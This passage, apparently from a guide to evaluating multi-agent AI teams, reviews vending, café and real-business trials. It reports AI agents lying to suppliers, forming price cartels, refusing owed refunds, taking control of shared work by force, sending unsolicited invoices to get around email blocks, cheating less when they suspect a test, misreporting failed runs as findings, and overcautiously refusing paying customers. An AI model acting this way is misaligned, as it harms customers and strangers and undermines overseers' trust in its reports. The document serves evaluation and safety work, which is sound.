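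Each run should last as long as the period the reliability claim covers, plus a few weeks for late consequences to appear. The bookkeeping claim covers three months, so a run includes 3,000 invoices and ten runs include 30,000. That is about how many the firm must process without a serious failure to support its limit of 1 serious failure in 10,000 invoices. The real firm would take two and a half years to receive that many. However, failures within one run can share a cause, so the 30,000 invoices provide less evidence than 30,000 independent tests would. The single-agent baseline should face the same ten streams of invoices and the same shocks.

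### What to record besides profit

Runs are easy to rank by final bank balance, but a company can reach a good balance by refusing refunds it owes, so the evaluator should also record several other things.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Gap from the true ledger | Sum of the differences between the team's books and the true ledger, ignoring plus and minus signs |
| Broken promises | Promises the team failed to keep, divided by all promises that have come due |
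| Recovery | Days from a shock until the gap is no larger than in the copy without the shock |
| Rule violations | Forbidden actions that agents took or attempted, counted in the harness's log |
| Spread | Best, median and worst run on each of the other measures |

The gap has to be calculated from absolute differences, because otherwise an entry $5,000 too high would cancel one $5,000 too low. The violations should include attempts that the software blocked. A blocked attempt to release a payment does no harm, but it shows what the agents might do with more access.

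Suppose the bank feed fails on day 40 in each of ten runs. In nine of them, the team recovers within a week and ends the quarter with a gap of $1,000. In the tenth, it posts an unexplained entry to make the ledger match the bank statement, and the gap stays at $18,000. The average final gap is $2,700, which matches none of the runs. The owner needs to know about the tenth run, and its trace will show which agent posted the entry and whether anyone objected.

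### One agent with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, is the best-known long trial. It tests one agent, which runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and loses the business if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. It searches for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week.

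Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or attract the agent with a good offer and then change the terms. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent has tools for notes and reminders, and is told that only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The table shows selected results from late September 2026. The figures for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

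| Model | Average final balance | Spread | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ±$1,074 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ±$2,094 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ±$1,181 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ±$1,338 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | ±$373 | 5 |

Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 differ by $245, much less than the spread of either, so their order could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Terra earned less than half as much as Astra but had by far the smallest listed spread. An owner who needs predictable results might care more about a small spread than a high average. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page takes its scores from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it does not confirm them independently.

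According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by negotiating persistently or switching suppliers. dvmblog's *evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026) reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's balance. It also says GPT-5.1 lost money by paying dishonest suppliers before receiving the goods.

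The original version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), produced more dramatic failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went off course, in which agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear relation to when the agent's context filled up, so a lack of memory was probably not the main cause. A run took about 2,000 interactions and five to ten hours, according to The Decoder. The current leaders' average results no longer show this kind of collapse, but an average of five runs can't show how often a rare collapse would occur.

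### Lies, refunds and price-fixing

Andon Labs also examines how the agents earn their money. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the figure on purpose. An evaluator could apply the same rule to the bookkeeping team's emails.

By this standard, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had paid the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, so a single decision could affect every later delivery. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most, so a model can do well in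 this simulation without deceit.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but each is scored separately. *Andon Labs*, a page on the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes an instruction that only the most profitable agents will continue after a year and that the others face shutdown. In four games between the newer models, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930.

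Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it every time and never took part, but it also refused refunds.

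Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed the misconduct to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and that the behavior disappeared when Anthropic removed this training from Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception or power-seeking, but the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and it earned less. The next model, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it lied to a supplier, was the only model to start price collusion in its Arena match, and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

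The explanation is plausible because the behavior changed with the training, but other parts of the training may have changed at the same time. Whatever the cause, a model's behavior can change sharply between versions, so a firm should repeat the trial whenever it changes the model, even if the new version scores better on everything else.

The instructions may also have encouraged the misconduct. They judged agents only on the final bank balance and threatened to get rid of all but the most profitable ones, and few employers do either. An evaluator should give the simulated team the instructions it will have in the real job. Removing direct channels between agents may not be enough to prevent collusion. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight agents, those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, agents still matched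 one another's prices to the penny by reading public listings.

### Simulated offices and a simulated town

Two older benchmarks are closer to office work, although each tests only a single agent. TheAgentCompany puts an agent in a simulated software company, with internal websites and colleagues played by language models. Each task starts afresh, so it is still a short-task benchmark. AccountingBench is more relevant to the bookkeeping firm. A model closed a real company's books month by month for a year, starting each month from its own earlier work. The best models of the time stayed close to an accountant's figures at first, but their errors accumulated over the year.

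Regmi and colleagues built a simulated town that has many more agents and runs for longer than most social simulations. Its 100 agents live in a copy of a district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. They work shifts, buy food and talk to one another, and some own a business and can set its prices and wages. In most runs, the agents use the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. Each agent has its own money and goals, so the town is a market rather than an organization with a shared job. It is still useful to an evaluator because the researchers could trace all the money in it.

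In towns where tourists arrived twelve times as often as in towns with few tourists, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. The exact accounts showed that this was because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each earned 3.07 times as much. But wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance, and businesses changed about 0.3% of their menu prices. Someone evaluating a bookkeeping team could use the true ledger in the same way to find where the effect of a shock stops or grows.

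In another experiment, the simulator gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents. After 311 simulated hours, they still held 96.7% of it. The other 80 agents in the same town were the comparison group, so differences between runs could not explain the result. An evaluator can use the same design by sending the team a false notice about payment terms for 20 of 100 suppliers, then comparing its errors on those 20 with its errors on the other 80.

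The town also shows how a trial's length can change its conclusion. Regmi and colleagues ranked the agents by wealth at the start and end of each run and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change.

| Simulated time | Runs | Rank correlation | Agents who changed wealth group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% |
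| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% |

Each wealth group is a fifth of the population. After two weeks, agents hardly seemed to move between groups, but by twelve weeks nearly half had moved to a different one. There was more movement in every 12-week run than in any 2-week run. The 26-week result is less certain because it comes from a single run.

Changing the model mattered more than removing the agents' memory tools. With gpt-oss-20b, failures of economic tools more than doubled and median wealth fell by 23%. Removing the memory tools had no detectable effect on the economic results, although six matched pairs of runs could easily miss a small effect. These agents mostly dealt with immediate needs, so the result is weak evidence that a bookkeeping team could manage without its notes.

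### Agents with a shared job

Trials in which several agents build something together are rarer. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured what fraction of the agents' proposed code changes became part of the main program, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

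The share of proposed changes that were merged fell as the swarms grew, steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In the swarms of 80, agents running on these models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its changes while its agents did substantial work on the same files. Assigning roles or naming one agent as chief executive made little difference.

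All the games were bad, whichever model made them. They did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were incomprehensible. A high merged share therefore shows that agents are not getting in one another's way, but not that the product is good. The bookkeeping team can't avoid conflict by working separately, because all five agents depend on the same ledger. Its evaluator should count both how many entries the agents complete and how many are correct.

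Anthropic also studied what happens when agents receive incompatible instructions. It told each of three copies of a model to convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The trial lasted four hours, with 120 episodes per model. Anthropic classified each episode by whether one agent took control by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled.

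With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. The newer models also settled sooner, mostly within two hours. But some of the Mythos truces came only after one agent had taken control and then given it back, so the final outcome alone makes those episodes look better than they were. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest between the three versions, and the losers abandoned the task their user had given them. A truce can therefore leave two of the three instructions unfulfilled without any human deciding that.

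An evaluator could give the bookkeeping team a milder conflict. The owner tells the manager agent to close May by the third of June, while the tax adviser tells the reconciliation agent to keep May open until a missing invoice arrives. The agents should ask the owner. The evaluator records whether they do, how long they take, and what they change in the meantime.

| Trial | Agents | Length | What it tests |
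|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | One | One simulated year | A single agent |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Several, each with its own business | One simulated year | Competitors |
| AccountingBench | One | Twelve months of books | A single agent |
| Town economy | 100, each with its own money | 2 to 26 simulated weeks | A market |
| Game-building swarms | 10 to 80 with one project | 12 real hours | An organization |
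| Conflicting tasks | Three with incompatible instructions | 4 real hours | Conflict over shared work |

None of these trials combines an organization, a shared job that lasts for months and a true ledger. A firm that wants all three has to build its own trial, but it can take the suppliers from Vending-Bench 2, the accounting checks from the town and the measures of cooperation from the swarms.

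### When agents notice the simulation

An agent that recognizes a simulation may behave differently than it would in real work. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of how Claude Fable 5.2 ran the vending machine. The model recognized the benchmark and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, including that every product had a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a setup when a supplier went out of business and treated customers' complaints as test questions. It placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts, bargained weakly and ranked 12th.

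The suspicion may have made the agent too cautious, but the result doesn't prove this. The previous version, Fable 5.1, also did poorly, averaging $5,422. The model's guesses were partly correct, since Andon Labs notes in its public description that suppliers may cheat or go out of business.

The evidence on cheating is better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line added, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in a different test that was not an obvious trap. A low violation rate in a simulation with obvious temptations may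 therefore be weak evidence of how agents behave when the temptations are subtler.

It is unclear how often awareness affects behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, which use readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But the audits give little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. An agent might behave well because it expects an inspection, or break rules because it thinks the victims are imaginary.

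The bookkeeping firm can run the same simulated month with and without a line telling the agents that it is a test. If their behavior changes, the owner should not rely on the results from either version. If it stays the same, the agents may act the same way in tests as in real work, or they may have detected the test without being told. Keeping the simulator private prevents future models from learning its rules, and basing it on the firm's own old documents makes the simulation harder to detect. Changing names and amounts keeps the agents from finding the answers in last year's ledger.

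### Kind simulators and small samples

A simulator can reward conduct that would fail in the real world. If simulated customers keep buying from a shop that refuses them refunds, refusing is the best policy, and the agents will look both profitable and dishonest because of how the designer built the simulator. A simulator can also block conduct that would work in the real world. In the town, agents' invitations to talk failed 97% of the time with Qwen, mainly because the software limited the number of conversations, which Regmi and colleagues say was their own design choice. The failures do show that the agents kept trying even though they received the same clear error message thousands of times.

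They also say that prices in the town may have been stable partly because the simulation began with fixed menus and agents rarely used the tool for changing them. They did not test whether workers would have received more of the extra revenue if business owners had been reminded that they could raise wages.

Before testing any agents, the evaluator can run a few simple programs through the simulated firm, such as one that approves every invoice and one that pays nobody. If either does well, the simulation is too easy. The human bookkeeper can also work through a simulated month. If she makes 8 errors per 1,000 invoices in her real work but only 1 per 1,000 in the simulation, the simulated invoices are too easy.

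Software faults can also mislead the evaluator. In an early version of the town, a fault in the software that ran gpt-oss corrupted 16% to 35% of the agents' actions, although a quick check with only three tools had shown 100% success. Regmi and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools with recorded requests from full runs. Setting exclusion rules in advance also keeps researchers from discarding only the results they dislike. Regmi and colleagues followed such a rule when they excluded a run because the number of tourists fell just below their preset limit, even though the run otherwise looked normal.

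A few runs of even a realistic simulator produce little evidence about rare disasters. After five runs without a collapse, a team's true collapse rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 runs without a collapse. A year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, so 29 runs would cost about $3,000 or $23,500. Running five agents to keep a firm's books may well cost more. Regmi and colleagues planned 30 runs for each condition but cut this to nine when they moved to their own servers and made the runs longer.

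Comparisons between two systems need fewer runs if both face the same events. If the team and the single agent were equally good, each would have an even chance of doing better in any matched pair. The probability that one of them wins all *n* pairs is then

2 × (1/2)ⁿ

If two systems are equally likely to win each matched pair, the chance that one of them wins every pair is 6.25% for five pairs, 3.1% for six and 0.4% for nine. A system that wins all six pairs can therefore be judged better at the usual 5% level, but six pairs can't show how often either system would fail badly.

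These weaknesses make simulation a poor way to estimate how often a team will fail in real work, but it is hard to replace as a way to find failures. Only a simulation lets the evaluator run the same month thirty times, change one instruction and see whether the error disappears. It is also the only setting where a team can pay a fraudster $60,000 without anyone losing real money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AIs run businesses in the real world, which removes the doubt about whether simulated customers are realistic, but the evaluator can't rerun a month that went badly.

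If three of the firm's ten simulated quarters end in a serious loss, and the simulator did not cause the losses, the owner has good reason to withhold the job. If no quarter ends in a serious loss, the true rate of such losses could still be as high as 26% per quarter within the simulation, and the real firm will have problems that nobody thought to simulate.

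## Trying the organization on small real jobs

A team that does well in simulation can move on to real work, starting where mistakes do little harm. At first, the team works alongside the firm's bookkeeper, and the firm only compares the two sets of books. Next, the team proposes actions, and the owner must approve each one. Then the team acts alone, with limits on how much money it can commit and how many people it can reach.

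### From parallel running to capped pilots

Before each stage begins, the owner should write down what would end it, as with the reliability claim. The table gives invented limits for the bookkeeping team.

| Stage | What the evaluator measures | What ends the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Errors by the team and the bookkeeper on the same invoices | A serious failure in the team's books, or more than 5 errors per 1,000 invoices two months in a row |
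| Acting with approval | Proposals the owner rejects or edits, planted mistakes the owner catches, and the owner's time | An attempt to act without approval, or an owner who catches fewer than 9 in 10 planted mistakes |
| Acting alone under caps | Errors that reach outsiders, complaints, and every time a person steps in | A serious failure, or an attempt to get around a cap |

In parallel running, the team receives the same invoices as the bookkeeper, but its emails never leave the firm. The team should keep its own ledger for the whole three months, because a fresh copy of the bookkeeper's ledger each month would erase the team's errors before they could build up.

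Suppose the two ledgers agree on 989 of the first 1,000 invoices. An accountant who doesn't know which ledger is which examines the other 11 and finds the team wrong on 4 and the bookkeeper wrong on 7. Those 4 errors are within the team's limit of 5, but the accountant also checks a random 200 of the matching entries and finds one that both got wrong, which suggests about 5 such errors among the 989. That brings the team to about 9 errors, which is over its limit, and the bookkeeper to about 12. One error in 200 gives only a rough estimate, but checking only the entries that differed would have missed the errors both ledgers share.

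The bookkeeper can also help the team without meaning to. If she questions a wrong invoice, the supplier's corrected version arrives in the mailbox that the agents read. The evaluator should mark these invoices and report them separately.

Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, advises large companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business to see where it fails (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). In a similar test, Epoch AI gave models separate tasks from its own work and judged them by the standard it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented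 those failures as a finding about the models. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step.

Once the team starts proposing real actions, the main danger is that the owner stops reading them. An owner who approves 196 of 200 proposals may have a good team or may be approving them unread. To find out, the evaluator can plant 20 wrong proposals over a few weeks and cancel any that the owner approves. If the owner catches 14, about 30% of the team's own mistakes probably get through too. The log should keep each proposal as the agents wrote it, because the owner's corrected version doesn't show the team's mistakes.

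When the team acts alone, the harness should enforce the caps. For example, it could let the team post entries and send emails without approval only for existing suppliers and invoices under $500, up to $10,000 a month. The owner would still release the payments. *Building a fully automated political ads agency* (Bohrnsen, 2026) describes a real pilot in which AI models ran ad agencies for four weeks to win subscribers to a newsletter. Spending was capped at $100 a week, so the experimenters knew in advance how much ad money they could lose.

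A pilot of a few hundred invoices is meant to find problems that earlier tests missed. It is far too small to show whether the organization stays within the limit on serious failures.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, published in December 2026, Andon Labs had three models start five real businesses each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The agents could create sub-agents. They had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds easily and sell something a customer could not get from a chatbot. They were not allowed to contact strangers to make sales.

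All 15 businesses lost money. In the table, spending is each model's revenue plus its loss.

| Model | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss | Sales | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 and $254 | 0 | $0 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 and $503 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 and $311 | 1 | $128 | $1,410 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, and it decided that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. Andon Labs attributes that decision more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). A program that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all 15 businesses, so profit is a poor measure here, even of commercial skill.

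Profit is an even worse measure of reliability. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not have, while Fable refused to enter a false birth date. The balance doesn't show these choices, although an owner choosing a bookkeeper would care about them more than about $53.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Fable's average loss was $113 larger than Astra's, but with five businesses each, the standard error of that difference is about $88, so the difference could easily be due to chance. One business, which sold printed programs for funerals, accounts for half of Fable's total loss. The advertising result is somewhat firmer. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people. Its eleven sales imply about 650 clicks, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 3%. The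 comparison is still rough because the typical rate comes from businesses selling other things.

The trial was too short to show whether any of the businesses could last. Even a sound business could lose money in its first three days, because it pays for advertising before it has repeat customers. In 77 hours, the bookkeeping team would process about 105 invoices and might not reach a month-end close. The published losses also leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not disclose.

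### Harm to people outside the business

Two trials by Bottleneck Labs caused much more harm than their balances suggest. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour run in July 2026 in which one agent took over an existing iPhone app with 61 users and $350, with instructions to grow the business as much as possible. Bot detectors kept the agent off many marketing sites. It then paid $99.50 for 50 testers to raise the number of users, and set up the campaign to reward them for buying the app. It also sent unwanted emails to people who had tested earlier versions, and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours. The app ended the day with no new revenue and 66 users, so an owner who looked only at the number of users would have seen 8% growth.

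In the second trial, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. The agents spent about $360 in total and earned nothing except $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Model fees came to another $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent, so leaving out fees can greatly understate the loss.

The agents also sent 2,797 emails. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8's messages, the agent noticed that the payment service Stripe emails invoices to customers. It sent strangers 50 invoices for unsolicited work, totaling $12,350, or 41 times its starting balance. In its reasoning, it called Stripe "a legitimate workaround for delivery". Grok collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and emailed them about a résumé service. One recipient complained publicly of receiving about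 three messages a day. When Grok reached its email limit, it also sent invoices, totaling $81.

A limit on emails therefore did not limit the number of people the agents bothered. The bookkeeping firm should cap how many outsiders the team can contact by any route, including invoices, web forms and calendar invitations. It should also treat any attempt to get around the cap, even a failed one, as a reason to end the pilot.

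Bottleneck Labs halted both runs and voided the invoices, so nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone. Staff learned of Qwen's behavior when recipients wrote to complain. A firm shouldn't rely on its suppliers to report such behavior. It can have software pause the team whenever the agents contact more new people in a day than the bookkeeper does in a week.

The trials can't show how often any model behaves this way, because each model had only one run. The instructions mentioned only money or growth, and the agents had unrestricted computers. Bottleneck Labs also benefits from the attention that striking results bring, and its headlines emphasize the worst behavior. It did publish the full traces of the second trial, so readers can check the incidents.

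### A shop that gained a manager

Few companies have published what happened when a real business went from one agent to several, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is one of the best accounts. In the first phase, in spring 2025, an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then offered them again within days. On March 31, it invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

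The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also added an agent to make custom merchandise and a manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's financial requests. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Under the manager, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole sale price. If Anthropic had tracked only discounts, the manager would have looked like a success. The manager approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers and denied the rest, more than 100. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the manager. It points out that the manager ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, which is also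 why a copy of an agent makes a poor reviewer.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, so the figures can't isolate the manager's effect. The bookkeeping firm could measure its own manager agent's effect better by switching the agent on and off in alternate weeks and changing nothing else. Anthropic judged that one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure requiring Claudius to research an item's price and delivery time before quoting them. The quoted prices were higher and the delivery times longer, but both were more realistic. The merchandise agent also did well, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

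People stopped the agents from making several mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and the manager agent were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It once announced that a member of staff was the new chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to put the manager agent back in charge. Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. The second phase therefore tested agents acting with human approval, and its profits came from the combined work of the agents and their human helpers.

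Petersson said in June 2026 that the vending machine had done so well that it became "a bit boring", and doubted that people could do much better. Lichtenberg gives no figures to support this, and Petersson's company builds such systems. In a test before the same conference, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent another of the company's agents a flood of requests. The agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said that the agent does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. This problem wouldn't show up in a pilot run in a quiet month, so the bookkeeping firm should include a busy month, or hold back some invoices and release them together.

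### A store, a café and a village

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of businesses with human employees. An agent called Luna has run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, since April 2026. In August, it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it. By September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The workers are legally employed by Andon Labs and have guaranteed pay, which limits how much Luna's mistakes can harm them.

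The company's café in Stockholm shows how the length of a trial can change its result. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, opened it in mid-April with $21,000. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports revenue of about $4,659 in the first two weeks. Mona had also made two one-off deals worth $1,269, one for free coffees and one to name a pastry after a startup. If the revenue includes these deals, they made up more than a quarter of it. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that by May 12 the café had taken in only $5,700 since opening and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup. In November, it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and Mona's model fees matched or exceeded revenue on many days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*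 (2026).

Those seven months amount to two shorter trials, because the model changed partway through. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 before GPT replaced it. That loss is smaller than the gap of more than $10,000 between spending and sales in May, so the two accounts probably count costs differently.

Mona's mistakes resemble the slow failures that short tests miss. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers and placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explains that Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of the text the model can read at once. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times. One of the resulting emergency deliveries came at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off.

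The AI Village, a project of AI Digest, has run for more than a year and is closer to an organization than a shop with one lead agent. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes how it grew from 4 agents working two hours a day to 27 agents working eight hours a day. The agents share a group chat and documents, and pursue goals such as opening merchandise stores, usually for one to three weeks each. Kozobarich calls the project a field site, not a controlled experiment, and reports no error rates or financial losses.

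After every 40 actions, each agent decides what to add to its memory file, and summarizes the file when it gets too long. A summary may say that the agent verified a document but leave out which parts it checked and what it was unsure about. During a session, agents often notice these omissions and look at their action logs. But after several summaries, only the conclusion is left, and other agents may copy it into their own documents and build on it.

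The Village's agents also write handbooks and lists of lessons that they fail to use, even though they can search the project's history. A large set of notes is therefore poor evidence that a team remembers what it has learned. In its pilot, the bookkeeping firm can count how often agents open a note before making a decision that depends on it, and how often the team repeats a mistake that its notes already describe.

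### Counting human help

A team looks more reliable than it is when people correct its mistakes and nobody records the corrections. Suppose a team is allowed 5 wrong invoices a month and finishes with 4, but the bookkeeper corrected 11 others along the way. Without her, the team would have left between 4 and 15 wrong, because its own review agent might have caught some or all of the 11 later. The evaluator should report both ends of this range.

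The published trials rarely allow such a calculation. Anthropic says its agents needed "a great deal of human support" but doesn't give the number of interventions or hours. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in offices, describes a better arrangement. Agents can ask the company for help with ordering and restocking but must pay a fee, so at least that help reduces their profit. In MMM-Bench, Astra filed 21 requests for human help, and Neon completed tasks that the other models tried to pass to a person. The number of requests is useful even if nobody grants them, because it can be used to estimate how much work the owner would have to do.

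Some helpers work outside the business. In the first Bottleneck Labs trial, the founder of a patient support group agreed to post about the app after the site's security check blocked the agent from doing so. The bookkeeping team might rely on a supplier who corrects its mistakes every month. To find this help, the evaluator has to read the team's incoming mail as well as its requests.

The firm can give all helpers one form for recording what they did, how long it took and what would probably have happened without their help. The record should include approvals, corrected prompts, restarted software and apologies to suppliers. The same helpers should use the same form for the single-agent baseline. Otherwise, the comparison may only show which system people were more willing to help.

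### What the simulators left out

Real trials exposed problems that are hard to imagine in advance. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and emailed city regulators in the names of two employees. Bottleneck Labs' first agent lost three hours when its browser used up the computer's memory, and it couldn't pay with a card because the bank's card service was broken. The bookkeeping team may run into a supplier's website that blocks bots, or a bank that sends its login code to the owner's phone.

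Real people also try harder to fool an agent than most scripted customers do. When Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of tricking Claudius, the company handed it to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who got it to give away its entire stock. Before its pilot, the bookkeeping firm could pay someone outside the project to spend a week trying to get a false invoice approved.

A team may also score well in simulation because the simulator never requires some of the decisions that real work does. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance on Andon Labs' simulated vending machine, yet the later GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing in MMM-Bench, where it refused to accept websites' terms of service for its businesses. The models and tasks differ, so this does not prove that the simulation was misleading. But it suggests that the firm should watch the team open an account or sign up for a service, because benchmarks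 seldom include these steps.

Nobody can rerun a real trial, but ZenML describes how Andon Labs makes "digital clones", which are simulated copies of a real business at a given moment. The bookkeeping firm could do the same after every surprise. For example, if the team agrees to a credit that the firm doesn't owe, the evaluator can restore a copy of the records and messages from just before that decision and repeat it as often as needed. If the mistake appears in only one run of 30, the evaluator will need many more runs to tell whether a change has helped.

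## Deciding how much work to hand over

After the pilot, the owner has results from seeded tests, claim audits, simulated quarters and a few months of real work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation to an AI as a choice under uncertainty, in which misaligned aims can count against handing work over even when the AI is more capable. The owner can make that choice separately for each of the bookkeeping team's tasks, comparing the cost of ordinary errors with the present arrangement. If a task exceeds the limit on serious failures, savings elsewhere do not make up for it.

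### The cost of ordinary errors

For each task, the monthly cost of using the team is

errors made × upper bound on escape rate × loss per escaped error + cost of checking + model fees

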